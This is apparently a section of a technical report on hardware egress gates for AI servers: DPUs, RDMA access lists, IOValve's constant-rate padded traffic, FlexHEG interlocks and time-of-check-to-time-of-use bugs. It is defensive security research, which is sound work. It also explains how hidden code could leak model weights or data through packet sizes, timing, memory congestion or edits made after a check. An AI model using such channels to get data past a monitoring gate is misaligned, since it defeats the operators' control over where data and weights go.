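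The fifth step is easy to miss because a BlueField DPU blocks the host's traffic when it starts. The block ends when the virtual switch on the Arm cores loads its default rules, which let traffic through. The operator has to replace those rules with ones that drop everything, and should check after each firmware update that the replacements still load first.

The list of destinations for a chatbot server can be very short, such as the machine that relays users' requests, the store that holds the model and a log collector. Data could leak through any of them, because a permitted machine may forward what it receives. Name servers are a common example, since they pass parts of a query to other servers. Using fixed addresses avoids the need for them.

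### Direct access or a copy through the DPU

A DPU can be placed between the host and the network in two ways. Lee and colleagues explain that the PCIe switch inside a BlueField-3 determines which of the DPU's components the host can use.

In the direct arrangement, the DPU exposes its internal network card to the host. The host's driver posts descriptors, the card reads host memory by DMA, and the DPU's processors only set the rules that the card applies to each packet. In the mediated arrangement, the host can reach only the DPU's processors. They copy each transfer into the DPU's own memory, examine it and operate the network card for the host.

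| | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the card's descriptors | The host | The DPU |
| What the DPU can enforce | Destinations and other fields that the card can match | The same, plus packet size, timing, headers and readable content |
| Can the host alter data after the check? | Possibly, if the check happens before the card reads host memory | No, because the DPU sends its own copy |
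| Measured cost | About 1 per cent of throughput in a hardware prototype | 2.1 to 4.1 per cent more time for fine-tuning language models |
| Best use | Fast traffic between accelerators | Output to users and other small transfers |

The direct figure comes from *SADRA* (Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026), which builds access checks into the hardware of an FPGA network card. The card carried 89.5 gigabits a second with the checks and 90 to 91 without them, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The mediated figure comes from Lee and colleagues, whose design also encrypts the traffic and evens out its timing. In their test of batch inference, where a model answers many prompts together, peak throughput fell by 1.4 per cent. Both workloads they tested exchange data in regular patterns, so irregular traffic might slow down more.

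The mediated arrangement gives much better assurance. With direct access, the host can use packet size, packet timing and unused header fields as covert channels, and the operator has to rely on the IOMMU to limit what the card reads. When the DPU builds the packets itself, the host controls their size, timing and unused header fields only if the DPU copies these from the host.

Even when an operator chooses DPU mode, software on the DPU's Arm cores may not inspect every packet. Packets initially pass through the cores on what NVIDIA calls the slow path, but software there can install rules that send packets along a fast path, which bypasses the cores. A virtual switch may examine only the first packet of a connection before moving the rest to the fast path. This works well for checking addresses, but a content check on the cores would miss everything after the first packet.

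### What the DPU can see

If the host encrypts its responses for the user, the DPU can read only addresses, ports, packet sizes and timing, much as with output from a confidential VM. NVIDIA states that firewalls built with DOCA Flow, its library for programming BlueField's packet hardware, also work on encrypted traffic. They can because they match addresses, ports and connection state, not the text.

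To check content, the operator has to end the user's encrypted connection at the DPU or at a machine beyond it. The host sends the answer in a form the DPU can read, and the DPU checks it and encrypts it for the user. The service's private key then stays off the host, so an intruder on the host cannot impersonate the service. But anyone who breaks into the DPU can read every answer.

The DPU should also reject output that is not in the expected format. Otherwise the host could encrypt stolen data so that the DPU would not recognise it.

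Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField 3*, a vendor's account, reports that one Arm core handled 6.6 gigabits of encrypted traffic a second in software and 13.6 with the DPU's encryption hardware, using 5 MB payloads. The faster rate is the same volume of data as about 850,000 two-kilobyte answers a second. Small answers carry more overhead, but a server's accelerators would still be unlikely to reach the limit. Traffic between accelerators could easily exceed it, because handling a BlueField-3's full 400 gigabits a second at that rate per core would take about 30 cores, and the device has at most 16.

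A machine beyond the DPU can run a slower and more thorough check on outgoing answers. The DPU then needs only one rule for those answers, which is to send them all to that machine. This design is probably easier to audit, but the link between the two needs its own encryption, and the checking machine becomes part of the gate.

Confidential VMs complicate both designs because the DPU can read only the memory that the VM shares. Under TDISP, the VM could accept the DPU and give it access to private memory. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving *Airlock*'s supervisor onto such a DPU, which would apply network and file rules outside both the workload and the host. They have not built this version, which would have to protect the DMA buffers, tie the DPU's rules to the right workload and leave no other path to the network.

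### The network between accelerators

Large AI servers usually connect to two networks. The front-end network carries users' requests, storage traffic and management traffic, while the accelerator fabric carries data between GPUs in different servers. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for a server with eight Rubin GPUs, the server connects to the fabric through eight ports on ConnectX-9 network cards and to the front end through separate Ethernet ports on the BlueField-4 DPU.

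A gate on that DPU therefore does not control traffic on the fabric. A GPU can send data through a ConnectX-9 card to another server, and from there it can leave if that server's gate is weaker. The fabric is also much faster than the front end. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that each compute tray in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system has four fabric links of 1.6 terabits a second and one 800-gigabit link to the DPU, so the front end has only a ninth of the total bandwidth. At full speed, the fabric links could carry 140 GB of weights to another machine in less than a fifth of a second.

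The fabric does not always need a gate at every server. If one operator runs all the machines on it, nothing else connects to it, and each machine has an equally strong gate on the front end, the operator can treat the whole cluster as one protected zone. Every machine is then only as well protected as the one with the weakest gate. This arrangement doesn't suit a cloud where customers share the fabric, because each customer's machines are outside the others' zones.

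BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the DPU's control to the fabric. A BlueField-4 DPU configures and monitors each ConnectX-9 card in the compute tray over dedicated connections that bypass the host. The cards enforce the rules in their own hardware. Customers can use the cards to move data but cannot reach their management functions.

NVIDIA says the DPU controls "all network I/O to and from the compute node". The DPU does control the rules for all this traffic, but the description could mislead someone designing a gate, because the fabric's data do not pass through the DPU, whose 800-gigabit link could not carry them. Astra is a direct arrangement, so it can limit which machines a GPU exchanges data with, but the DPU cannot examine the content.

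Astra's rules should also cover GPU-initiated networking. They take effect inside the network card, after a request has reached its queue, so it should not matter whether the CPU or the GPU made the request. They apply only to network cards, so the operator still has to restrict NVLink traffic with partitions.

The public evidence for Astra comes from NVIDIA. At Hot Chips in August 2026, the company showed a chart of bandwidth rising in line with the number of cards, and a live demonstration in which the DPU monitored the cards' traffic. ServeTheHome reported both but did not test the system. Neither the chart nor the demonstration shows whether a customer with full control of the host could change the rules or get a packet past them. Independent researchers have tested similar checks on a BlueField-3 and on FPGA cards. Their work makes Astra's approach plausible but does not confirm that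 its isolation holds.

Astra is also available only in "select NVIDIA Rubin platforms" with ConnectX-9 cards, according to NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet. Operators of older servers can keep the fabric physically separate, apply access rules at its switches or put a DPU on each fabric port. NVIDIA estimates that giving every card its own processor, memory and management connection takes four times as much power as Astra, but this is the vendor's comparison with its own product.

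### Access lists for RDMA

Rules for the fabric have to account for RDMA. Chen, Zhang and colleagues presented *JANUS*, an access-control system for clouds that offer RDMA, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, and explained why ordinary firewall rules do not work in those clouds.

A typical firewall rule matches five fields: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the protocol. An RDMA read and an RDMA write between the same two machines can have the same values in all five, so an operator cannot use such a rule to allow reads but forbid writes. RDMA data also bypass the host's kernel, so a firewall in the kernel never receives the packets.

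Earlier systems for RDMA cover only part of the traffic. LITE and MasQ check a connection when it opens but not the packets that follow, so an attacker can forge packet headers to take over someone else's connection. FreeFlow passes traffic through software on the host and controls the opening and closing of connections. Bedrock checks data packets in a network switch but does not check the messages that set up connections. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, FreeFlow could block one of five kinds of unauthorised access, and Bedrock could block two.

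*JANUS* has rules for all five. Its rules can match the two machines, the number that identifies a connection's endpoint, the type of operation and the memory address. A controller sends the rules to a BlueField-3 in each server, and small processors in the card's data path check every packet against them. Applications need no changes because the host still uses ordinary RDMA commands.

A gate must match the type of operation because remote machines can fetch data with reads of their own. The operator has to restrict these incoming reads as well as outgoing writes and messages, and let the reads reach only memory that holds released output.

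The memory rule matches the address where an access begins but not its length, so a permitted read could continue past the end of the permitted range. The network card's own limits should stop the read at the edge of the memory the host has registered. The operator should therefore make sure the registered region is no larger than the permitted range and that an untrusted host cannot enlarge it.

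Chen and colleagues connected two servers with a 200-gigabit link and loaded 300,000 rules. They tested with large packets, typical of training a language model, and small requests of 88 to 1,480 bytes, typical of a database. The table shows the 99th-percentile delay for large packets.

| System | Place of the check | Large packets, Gbit/s | Small requests, Gbit/s | Delay, microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
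| No access list | None | 197 | 121 | 3.64 |
| *JANUS* | DPU | 195 | 102 | 4.33 |
| Bedrock | Network switch | 198 | 19.2 | 7.06 |
| FreeFlow | Software on the host | 24.6 | 11.8 | 64.93 |

Running the checks on the DPU had almost no effect on throughput with large packets but reduced it by 16 per cent with small ones. The method might not keep up with a newer fabric, because the DPU's data-path processors were already 94 per cent busy without the access list and 98 per cent busy with it, and a Vera Rubin fabric link is eight times as fast as the one in the test. Chen and colleagues suggest building the checks into the network card's hardware, which is also where Astra enforces its rules.

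If the DPU applies a large update to its rules one rule at a time, some traffic follows the old policy while the rest follows the new one. *JANUS* avoids this by preparing the new rules in a second table and switching to it only when the table is complete. When Chen and colleagues added 100 rules to block a stream of traffic, the stream stopped all at once instead of tapering off.

Detailed rules are also easy to get wrong. In the published example of the policy language, one rule denies reads that the accompanying explanation describes as permitted. This mistake would soon be noticed because the application would stop working. A rule that permitted something it should deny would let data out without causing any fault, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking policies with existing network verification tools.

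*JANUS* assumes that the DPUs, the switches and the operator can be trusted and that attackers control only hosts. It also checks each packet separately, so it cannot limit how much data leaves over an hour.

*SADRA*, a system by Rasifard and colleagues, controls access to memory and accelerators in other machines. It checks each request at both ends of the connection because, they argue, a check at one end is not enough. The sender's card can tell which process made a request, but its record of permissions may be out of date. The destination's card holds the current permissions but cannot verify which process made the request.

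If an operator withdraws a finished genomics pipeline stage's access to shared memory, the sender's card may not have received the change and may still approve a request, but the destination's card will refuse it. When running a recommendation model from Meta, the system stayed within 1.8 per cent of its speed without checks. Rasifard and colleagues proved the design's security properties for a formal model of it. The proof assumes that the cards' firmware works correctly, and it does not cover physical or timing attacks.

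For an operator with a single protected zone, the second check is most useful at machines that hold data, such as storage servers. They can refuse a request even if the sender's gate has failed.

### Shared storage as an exit

Shared storage can leak data just as a local drive can, because a program in the protected zone can save a file that a machine outside the zone reads later. The machine running the program contacts only an approved storage server, so checking its destinations would not reveal the leak.

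This is more serious during training because the software regularly saves all the model's weights to storage so that it can resume after a failure. A limit on the volume written to storage would have to allow these files, so the operator has to control who can read them afterwards.

NVIDIA's DOCA Vault uses a BlueField-4 DPU to control the host's access to files. The DPU presents networked storage to the host as a local drive, so the host's requests go through the DPU without special software. Vault examines each request to open, read or write a file, and allows it only if the policy permits that action for that program and file. NVIDIA says the policy remains in force even if an intruder takes over the host's operating system, and that DOCA enforces network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits a second. NVIDIA's announcement includes no tests of either claim.

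Vault's method of identifying programs is a weak point. It relies on DOCA Argus, which reads the host's memory by DMA and finds the kernel's records of running programs. The host cannot switch Argus off, but an intruder who controls the kernel can probably alter those records, so a malicious program might appear to be the approved one. Rules based on which server sent the request are safer, because the DPU can identify the host it is attached to.

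Argus also needs the DPU to have read access to host memory, which a strict IOMMU policy would deny to a network device. An operator has to decide whether the monitoring is worth that exception. Argus should be unable to read a confidential VM's private memory unless the VM has accepted the DPU as a trusted device.

Vault does not restrict what a program puts in a file it has permission to write, so an approved log file could contain a password or part of a model. It covers file-based storage but not object stores that programs reach through web requests, and it has no control over a drive plugged directly into the server.

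It is safer to treat shared storage like the staging buffer. Machines in the protected zone get read-only access to model files and datasets, and write their results to a separate volume that no outside machine can read. The gate checks each result and copies it to a second volume for release. Saved models stay on a third volume, which only machines in the zone can reach. The storage server should enforce these permissions too, so that a fault in one DPU does not expose the files.

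### Building the check into the network card

A locked-down DPU protects an operator from its own hosts and customers. It gives outsiders, such as a regulator or another country, little reason to trust the operator, because the operator can change the DPU's rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), consider hardware that could give outsiders this assurance. It would let AI developers prove claims about how they use their accelerators without revealing their models.

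A FlexHEG device has two parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure reveals tampering or disables the accelerator in response. Petrie and Aarne compare several places for the guarantee processor or its software:

| Placement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip or circuit board | Best access to data and hardest to tamper with | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
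| Firmware in the accelerator | Quicker to introduce and close to the data | Depends on existing hardware security and the manufacturer's signature |
| Network card | Sits in the path of data between servers and is replaceable | Has to keep up with the network |
| Server's management module | Easy to replace without slowing the accelerator | Lies outside the main data path, so false readings are easier to supply |
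| Software on the host's processor | Quickest to introduce | Cannot stop the operator from running other software |

The best protection would take the longest to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guarantee hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when their report appeared, the new hardware would have replaced the old between late 2028 and early 2033.

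They therefore see the network card as a promising option for existing accelerators. It would act as an "interlock", a component that data must pass through on the way in or out. The interlock's designers can treat the accelerator as a black box, so they need little information from its manufacturer. However, large cloud companies already have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, and replacing them would be expensive.

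The card's position also limits what it can check. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 moves only 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe towards the wider network, far less than it exchanges with its own memory or over NVLink. A card with access to only the PCIe traffic can control what leaves a server, which is enough for a gate, but proving what the accelerator computed would be much harder.

FlexHEG's method of forming a cluster could improve an ordinary gate. The operator declares which devices may communicate, and each guarantee processor creates an encryption key for its own output and sends that key only to approved recipients. Other machines can't read the data, even if a misconfigured switch sends it to them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's PCIe traffic would take computing work equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's capacity. All of a sender's recipients share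 one key, so an attacker who breaks into any of them can read everything the sender transmits to the group.

An operator protecting its own weights or its customers' data has little reason to wait for FlexHEG, because a DPU can already refuse the host's commands and restrict where data can be sent, if the data centre keeps intruders away from the hardware. If outsiders need assurance, they must be able to verify the DPU's software and prevent the operator from changing it alone. FlexHEG would prevent unilateral changes by accepting an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it. The hardware would also need an enclosure, because an operator with physical access could otherwise connect the accelerator to a different network card.

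## A worked design: IOValve's staged and evenly timed traffic

A DPU that allows traffic only to approved destinations may still let the host decide how large packets are and when they leave. Code on the host can use either to signal to anyone watching the network, for example by sending a long packet for a 1 and a short one for a 0, or by delaying a packet only when it stands for a 1. Encryption does not prevent this, because the watcher needs only the sizes or times.

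Lee and colleagues built IOValve to close these covert channels. It comes closest of the published systems to a complete gate for AI workloads. The host puts outgoing data in a staging buffer that the network card cannot read. The DPU copies the data into its own memory and sends encrypted messages of equal size at fixed intervals, even when the host has nothing to send. It sends everything under the data owner's keys to machines that the owner has named, without examining the content.

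### Whom the data's owner has to trust

IOValve is meant for an organisation, such as a bank or a government agency, that rents servers to train or run models on confidential data. It protects the data from the software that processes them and from all the cloud provider's software, including the hypervisor and the network switches. Lee and colleagues distrust the processing software because nobody can realistically vet an operating system, GPU drivers, NCCL, PyTorch and everything these depend on.

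The owner still has to trust the DPU's firmware and software, the provider's hardware and the physical security of the data centre. IOValve's threat model excludes all physical attacks, even simple ones such as changing the configuration of the main board. Lee and colleagues justify this by arguing that a large cloud company would lose too much business by cheating its customers. They add that although thousands of employees and any number of outside hackers could attack through software, few people work inside a data centre, and those few work under cameras and guards and can reach only one site.

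That reasoning suits a company renting from a large provider. It is much weaker if the attacker is a state that could place someone on the site, or if the operator itself has a reason to cheat, as in the agreements that FlexHEG is meant to support.

IOValve protects only confidentiality. A compromised host can return wrong results or stop working, so the owner cannot be sure that a model fine-tuned this way is free of tampering.

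Earlier sandboxes ran on the same processor as the code they confined, so the code had many ways to signal through timing, using shared caches and other components. Lee and colleagues instead confine a whole physical server with a single tenant, so that the network cable is its only connection to the outside. IOValve therefore needs entire machines and does not work for virtual machines.

After locking down and attesting the DPU, the owner gives it secret keys and a list of partners, and the DPU installs the owner's chosen system on the host. If the owner has no DPU on its premises, the server's DPU stores all the input before passing it to the host, and holds the results to deliver later. The traffic to the owner then reveals nothing about the timing of the host's work.

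### One message, from host to host

Suppose server A has data for server B. Both hosts keep their data in ring buffers, which are fixed sets of slots that software fills in order, going back to the first after the last. The transfer runs as follows:

1. NCCL passes the data to the adapter, a small library on A's host. The adapter writes them to the next free slot of a ring buffer in host memory and advances the head index, which marks that slot.
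2. A program on A's DPU, the puller, regularly reads the head index by DMA. If it finds a new item and the DPU has room, the DPU's DMA engine copies the item into DPU memory, which the host cannot reach.
3. At each fixed interval, another program on the DPU, the regularizer, uses RDMA to read the state of the receive buffer on B's DPU. It then writes one message there, padding the item if it is smaller than the standard size. Lee and colleagues used 256 KiB for their application tests.
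4. If no item is waiting, or B's buffer is full, the regularizer sends a dummy message of the same size to an area that B's DPU ignores.
5. Hardware on A's DPU encrypts all of this traffic, so a watcher cannot tell real messages from dummies.
6. A third program, the pusher, copies the item from B's DPU into a ring buffer in B's host memory, where NCCL collects it.

The number of connections could also serve as a signal, so the DPUs open one lasting connection for each pair of servers during setup. The adapter merges all of a program's connections into it.

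The host posts no descriptors, so it never gives the DPU an address to read. The puller computes each slot's address from its own index and uses the host's index only to check whether data is waiting. A host that reports a false index can therefore make the DPU pull old or meaningless data from the ring buffer, but cannot direct it to other memory.

Fixed sizes and few message types also leave less room for programming errors. The code for the puller, pusher, regularizer and ring buffer is fewer than 2,000 lines of C, although the owner must also trust the DPU's operating system and libraries.

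The design depends on the host being unable to write to DPU memory. Lee and colleagues say BlueField blocks such writes by default, citing a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Anyone copying the design should test that default on their own firmware.

### Keeping the two sides consistent

The host and the DPU each keep a record of their position in a shared ring buffer, and each has to read the other's. They have different kinds of processor and communicate over PCIe, so they cannot use the locks that programs on one machine use. Without some check, the DPU might copy the host's record while the host is still updating it.

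IOValve puts one counter at the start of each record and another at the end. To change a record, the writer adds one to the first counter, updates the index, and then sets the second counter equal to the first. The reader copies the record from start to end and uses it only if the counters match.

For example, suppose both counters are at 7 and the head index is at 3. The host stores an item in slot 3, sets the first counter to 8, moves the index to 4 and sets the second counter to 8. If the DPU copies the record during this update, it may get mismatched counters, 8 and 7. It then discards the copy and picks up the item at a later poll.

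A single counter could also work, but the reader would have to check it both before and after reading the index. With a pair of counters, the reader can fetch everything in one DMA command, which matters because these commands are slow.

The check can miss a change that begins just after the DPU has read the first counter. The DPU might then read 7, the new index and 7 again, so the counters match even though the index has changed. This seems harmless here, because the host stores the item before moving the index and the DPU needs only that one index. A designer who adds fields that must change together would need a stricter check, such as reading the counters in the opposite order.

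### Why the DPU pulls

When other programs use host memory heavily, an ordinary network card takes longer to read each packet from it, so the packet leaves late. *Understanding Host Interconnect Congestion* (Kumar, Elmeleegy and colleagues, 2022) reports that in production clusters, contention for host memory or the IOMMU can cause queueing delays of hundreds of microseconds between the card and the CPU.

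Malicious code can cause such delays deliberately, even if it has no network access. While a legitimate program sends data, the malicious code loads the memory to signal a 1 and leaves it idle to signal a 0.

IOValve's card reads only DPU memory. If congestion on the host delays the puller, the regularizer sends a dummy message at the usual time and the real data in a later one. This slows the job down, but the traffic on the cable should look the same.

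The DPU pulls data from the host, so the DPU controls the pace of transfers and the host cannot start one. If the host pushed data into DPU memory instead, it would control when the data arrived and how fast. It could then flood the DPU's memory or internal links while the DPU was using them, and the resulting delays would again be visible on the network.

### What the timing tests found

Lee and colleagues measured the round-trip time of a 64-byte RDMA write, repeating each measurement 1,000 times. In one test, a program on the receiving server saturated host memory from every processor core. The host had no way to start large transfers to the DPU, so in the other test a program tried to congest the DPU's PCIe switch by constantly reading the DPU's configuration registers.

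| Congestion on the host | Delay using host memory | K–S statistic | Delay using DPU memory | K–S statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 microseconds | – | 7.04 microseconds | – |
| Memory | 8.75 microseconds | 1 | 7.09 microseconds | 0.069 |
| PCIe | 20 per cent longer | 0.997 | 0.85 per cent longer | 0.09 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) statistic measures how much two sets of delays differ, here those measured with and without congestion. It is the largest difference, across all possible delays, between the shares of the two sets that fall below a given delay. A value of 1 means that the sets do not overlap, so a watcher could tell from a single measurement whether the host's memory was busy. With a value of 0.069, a watcher using the best cut-off would guess correctly about 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

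The remaining signal is very weak but may not be zero. If the measurements were independent, chance alone would produce a value of 0.069 or more only about 2 per cent of the time, and 0.09 or more less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Slow drift between test runs could explain values this high, or a little of the congestion may be getting through. Even if it is, a watcher using that cut-off would need roughly 300 measurements for each bit.

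A larger uncertainty is that Lee and colleagues ran these tests without the puller or the regularizer, whose delays would have hidden the effect of congestion. In the complete system, the puller copies data into DPU memory only when the host has something to send, while the card reads from the same memory. The host might therefore be able to disturb the card slightly by choosing when to offer data.

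Lee and colleagues expect congestion in the PCIe switch to have little effect because, they say, a direct mesh connects the BlueField-3's network card and Arm cores. *TurboRetry* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a PCIe switch between the Arm cores and the processor on the network path.

Fixed intervals should hide small disturbances if the regularizer keeps to them exactly. That is difficult in software because real data arriving can slightly delay a program that sends on a timer. *On Effectiveness of Link Padding for Statistical Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Fu, Graham and colleagues, 2003) studies how well padded traffic withstands statistical analysis. An operator who copies IOValve should record packet times with the whole system running, once while the host is idle and once while it is sending as much as it can.

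### What even traffic costs

IOValve's performance overhead depends on how much a job computes between exchanges and how large those exchanges are. Lee and colleagues compared IOValve with ordinary NCCL, in which the network card reads and writes host memory directly. The collective operations in the table are exchanges that involve every GPU in a group, for instance to add up their results.

| Test | Effect of IOValve |
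|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 2.1 to 4.1 per cent more time |
| Batch inference with the smaller Llama 3 | 0.2 to 8.5 per cent lower throughput; 1.4 per cent at the best batch size, 20 prompts |
| Training and fine-tuning a model for molecular simulation | 3.4 to 5.1 per cent more time |
| Collective operations on more than 30 MB | 18.7 to 39.1 per cent lower throughput |
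| Collective operations on less than 2 MB | Throughput up to about six times lower |

Each transfer takes three steps instead of one, which raised the delay of a single message by between 77 per cent and 2.8 times. The applications lost much less performance than the collective operations because they spend most of their time computing.

Small transfers lose the most performance because their messages are mostly padding. Two kilobytes of data fill less than 1 per cent of a 256 KiB message. Reducing the message size to 64 KiB cut the largest loss for small collective operations from about sixfold to 3.5-fold. Allowing several message sizes would waste less bandwidth, but the host could then leak information through its choice of size. Lee and colleagues leave open how much of this leakage would be acceptable.

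The 1.4 per cent figure for inference is probably too low for an ordinary serving system. Lee and colleagues turned off the key-value cache to make the test more repeatable. The cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Without it, the GPUs exchange data about every token so far instead of only the newest one. With the cache on, each exchange for 20 prompts would be about 160 KiB, assuming 4,096 two-byte values per token, which is in the range where IOValve lost the most throughput.

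### What two servers leave untested

The test system consisted of two servers, each with one NVIDIA Tesla P40, a GPU from 2016. A single 100-gigabit cable connected their DPUs, with no network switch between them.

Modern GPUs would finish computing much sooner, so network delays would make up a larger share of the total time. If faster GPUs cut a job from 100 minutes to 20 and IOValve still added four minutes, the overhead would rise from 4 to 20 per cent.

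The comparison also leaves out the fastest ordinary route, peer-to-peer transfers between the GPU and the DPU. Both systems sent all data through host memory instead. An operator who now uses GPUDirect RDMA would also lose those direct transfers and could see a larger slowdown than Lee and colleagues measured.

DPU memory bandwidth could become the limit at higher speeds. Every byte that IOValve sends or receives goes into DPU memory and out again, so running a BlueField-3 at its full 400 gigabits a second in both directions would create about 200 gigabytes a second of memory traffic. *Demystifying Datapath Accelerator Enhanced Off-path SmartNIC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the host in its test server had 2.7 times the memory bandwidth of the BlueField-3, which has only two memory channels.

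Wahlgren and colleagues also found that DPU memory was the bottleneck when they moved message routing from the host to a BlueField-3. Of their five programs, the two that communicated most did not get faster, and one slowed to 0.83 times its original speed. Their software sorted and copied messages on the Arm cores. IOValve might do better because it leaves the copying to DMA hardware.

More servers also mean more dummies. The regularizer sends to its partners in turn, so in a group of eight servers each partner would get one message in seven. If a job sent data to only one neighbour at a time, about six-sevenths of the traffic would be dummies. The owner could reduce the waste by listing only the partners a job needs, but would have to know which ones before the job started.

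### Middleboxes, sidecars and adaptive shaping

Lee and colleagues considered two other places for the gate. One is a middlebox, a separate machine or programmable switch on the network path. They rejected it because the cloud provider usually runs a middlebox for many servers, and giving each customer a private one for every server would be less practical. A middlebox would also have to handle whatever packets the host sent, so the host could overload it and create a new timing channel.

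A sidecar is a proxy that runs on the same machine as the program it controls. It depends on an operating system or hypervisor that IOValve does not trust, and it shares hardware with the program it is supposed to confine.

The case against sidecars is strong, but the case against middleboxes depends on who operates them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for a whole data centre that lets an outside verifier check whether the operator is sending out the results of undeclared work. The gateway overwrites header fields that could carry hidden data, holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Optical splitters let both parties watch the gateway, so neither has to trust the other's processors. Nobody has yet tested a complete device.

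Their estimates show why releasing packets on a schedule is not enough. A 100-gigabit link can carry about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in a 10-millisecond window. An operator could send about 19 bits per window by varying only the number of packets, and much more by varying the order of packets from different connections. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix the number of packets per connection and their order, which brings the design close to IOValve's constant traffic. Opening and closing connections would still carry some information, which IOValve avoids by keeping its connections open.

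At 19 bits per window, 140 GB of weights would take nearly nineteen years to leak, but a ten-character password would take about 50 milliseconds. Constant traffic is therefore much more useful for protecting private data than for protecting weights.

Constant traffic wastes bandwidth when demand varies, so other systems adapt to the load. *NetShaper* adapts within a mathematical limit on what traffic reveals, and lets users trade privacy against bandwidth and delay. *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (2026) presents Securitas, which splits packets and inserts extra ones. Securitas reduced the accuracy of attacks by up to 96 per cent while using about 43 times less bandwidth than earlier defences.

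These methods mainly address honest programs that reveal information by accident. A malicious program can vary its demand to change the adapted traffic, and can repeat a signal until it stands out from the noise. Lee and colleagues chose a constant rate because statistical guarantees are hard to maintain against such a program. *Pacer*, an earlier system for cloud customers, shares part of their design. It shapes traffic outside the customer's virtual machine and keeps activity inside the machine from affecting the shaped traffic.

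### Why chatbots are a poor fit

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that IOValve is less suitable for chatbots, because prompt and answer lengths are hard to predict and users expect quick replies. The user's side would have to exchange fixed-size messages with the DPU, and messages large enough for most text would waste a lot of bandwidth.

Smaller messages would help if the service sent each token separately. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the formatting around a streamed token adds about 200 bytes. If 10,000 users each received a message every 20 milliseconds, 256 KiB messages would require 131 gigabytes a second, more than twice what a BlueField-3 can send. Messages of 256 bytes would require only 128 megabytes a second.

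The DPU would then have to send half a million messages a second to a changing set of users, whereas IOValve has a few fixed partners. It would also have to keep sending to each user after an answer ended, or a watcher could infer the answer's length. A service that handles private records could instead hold each answer until it is complete, pad it to a standard length and send it at the next fixed time, but users would no longer see the answer appear word by word.

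## Checking output and releasing it

IOValve sends whatever its host supplies to partners that the data's owner has named, so it doesn't need to check whether each output may leave. A gate that serves chatbot users or outside systems must check each output before releasing it, and the check must suit what the operator wants to stop. The gate must also ensure that it sends exactly the bytes it checked.

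### The release procedure

Suppose, as in the two-GPU server, that the accelerator can write to the staging buffer and only the gate can put output in the outgoing area. The gate then handles each result as follows:

1. The accelerator writes the result to the staging buffer and a completion value to the command area. The gate treats that value only as a hint that data are waiting. It takes the buffer's location from its own settings, reads the claimed length once and rejects any length above its limit.
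2. The gate copies the result into private memory that the accelerator cannot write to.
3. It checks the copy.
4. It builds a new message in a fixed format from the values it has checked.
5. It writes the decision to a log.
6. It puts the new message in the outgoing area and posts a descriptor for the network card.
7. It erases the result from the staging buffer and lets the accelerator use the space again.

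If any step fails, the gate sends nothing. Failures include a checking program that crashes or runs out of time, a format the gate does not recognise, and a full log. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a filter that stops unexpectedly from one that rejects content. The gate has to withhold the output in both cases. If it sent everything that no filter had rejected, crashing the filter would be enough to get data out.

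This rule lets anyone who can crash the checker interrupt the service. If an operator keeps a bypass for such outages, the bypass is another path to the network and belongs in the inventory.

Instead of copying the output, the gate can revoke the accelerator's write access to the buffer and check the output in place. Before checking, it must wait for the IOMMU to confirm the invalidation, because under deferred invalidation the accelerator could keep its access for some time. It must also wait until any translations cached on the accelerator have been invalidated and any writes that have passed the IOMMU have reached memory.

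Copying the result is faster than revoking the accelerator's write permission only when the result is small. At 10 gigabytes a second, copying two kilobytes takes 0.2 microseconds, and copying 77 megabytes takes nearly eight milliseconds. Revoking permission requires an invalidation that takes several thousand processor cycles, or at least a microsecond. It also doesn't stop software on the host from changing the buffer. Copying is the safer default because the gate only has to protect its own memory.

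A confidential VM's private pages are a suitable place for the copy because the IOMMU blocks ordinary devices from writing to them, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs. If the serving software's VM has accepted the accelerator through TDISP, the gate should run in another VM that has not accepted it.

### Changes after the check

The timeline below shows what can happen if the gate checks the staging buffer while the accelerator can still write to it. The times are illustrative.

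| Time, microseconds | Accelerator | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Writes a harmless answer and signals completion | |
| 2 | | Starts checking the staging buffer |
| 10 | | Approves the answer |
| 11 | Replaces the answer with a patient's record | |
| 12 | | Copies the buffer to the outgoing area |
| 13 | | Tells the network card to send it |

The gate classified the harmless answer correctly and then sent the record, so a more accurate check would not have helped. If the gate had made its copy at 2 microseconds and used only that copy afterwards, the change at 11 microseconds would have had no effect. The accelerator might write while the gate is copying, which could leave a mixture of old and new bytes in the copy. This mixture is safe because the gate checks the same bytes that it would send.

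Security engineers call this flaw a time-of-check-to-time-of-use bug, and it is common wherever trusted code shares memory with untrusted code. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on systems that isolate device drivers, describes drivers that change shared data after the kernel has checked them. It gives the example of RLBox, a tool that copies incoming data, then checks and uses only the copy. *TÄMU* (2026) reproduces a known bug of this kind in a trusted application, a small program that runs in a processor's secure area and shares memory with the ordinary operating system.

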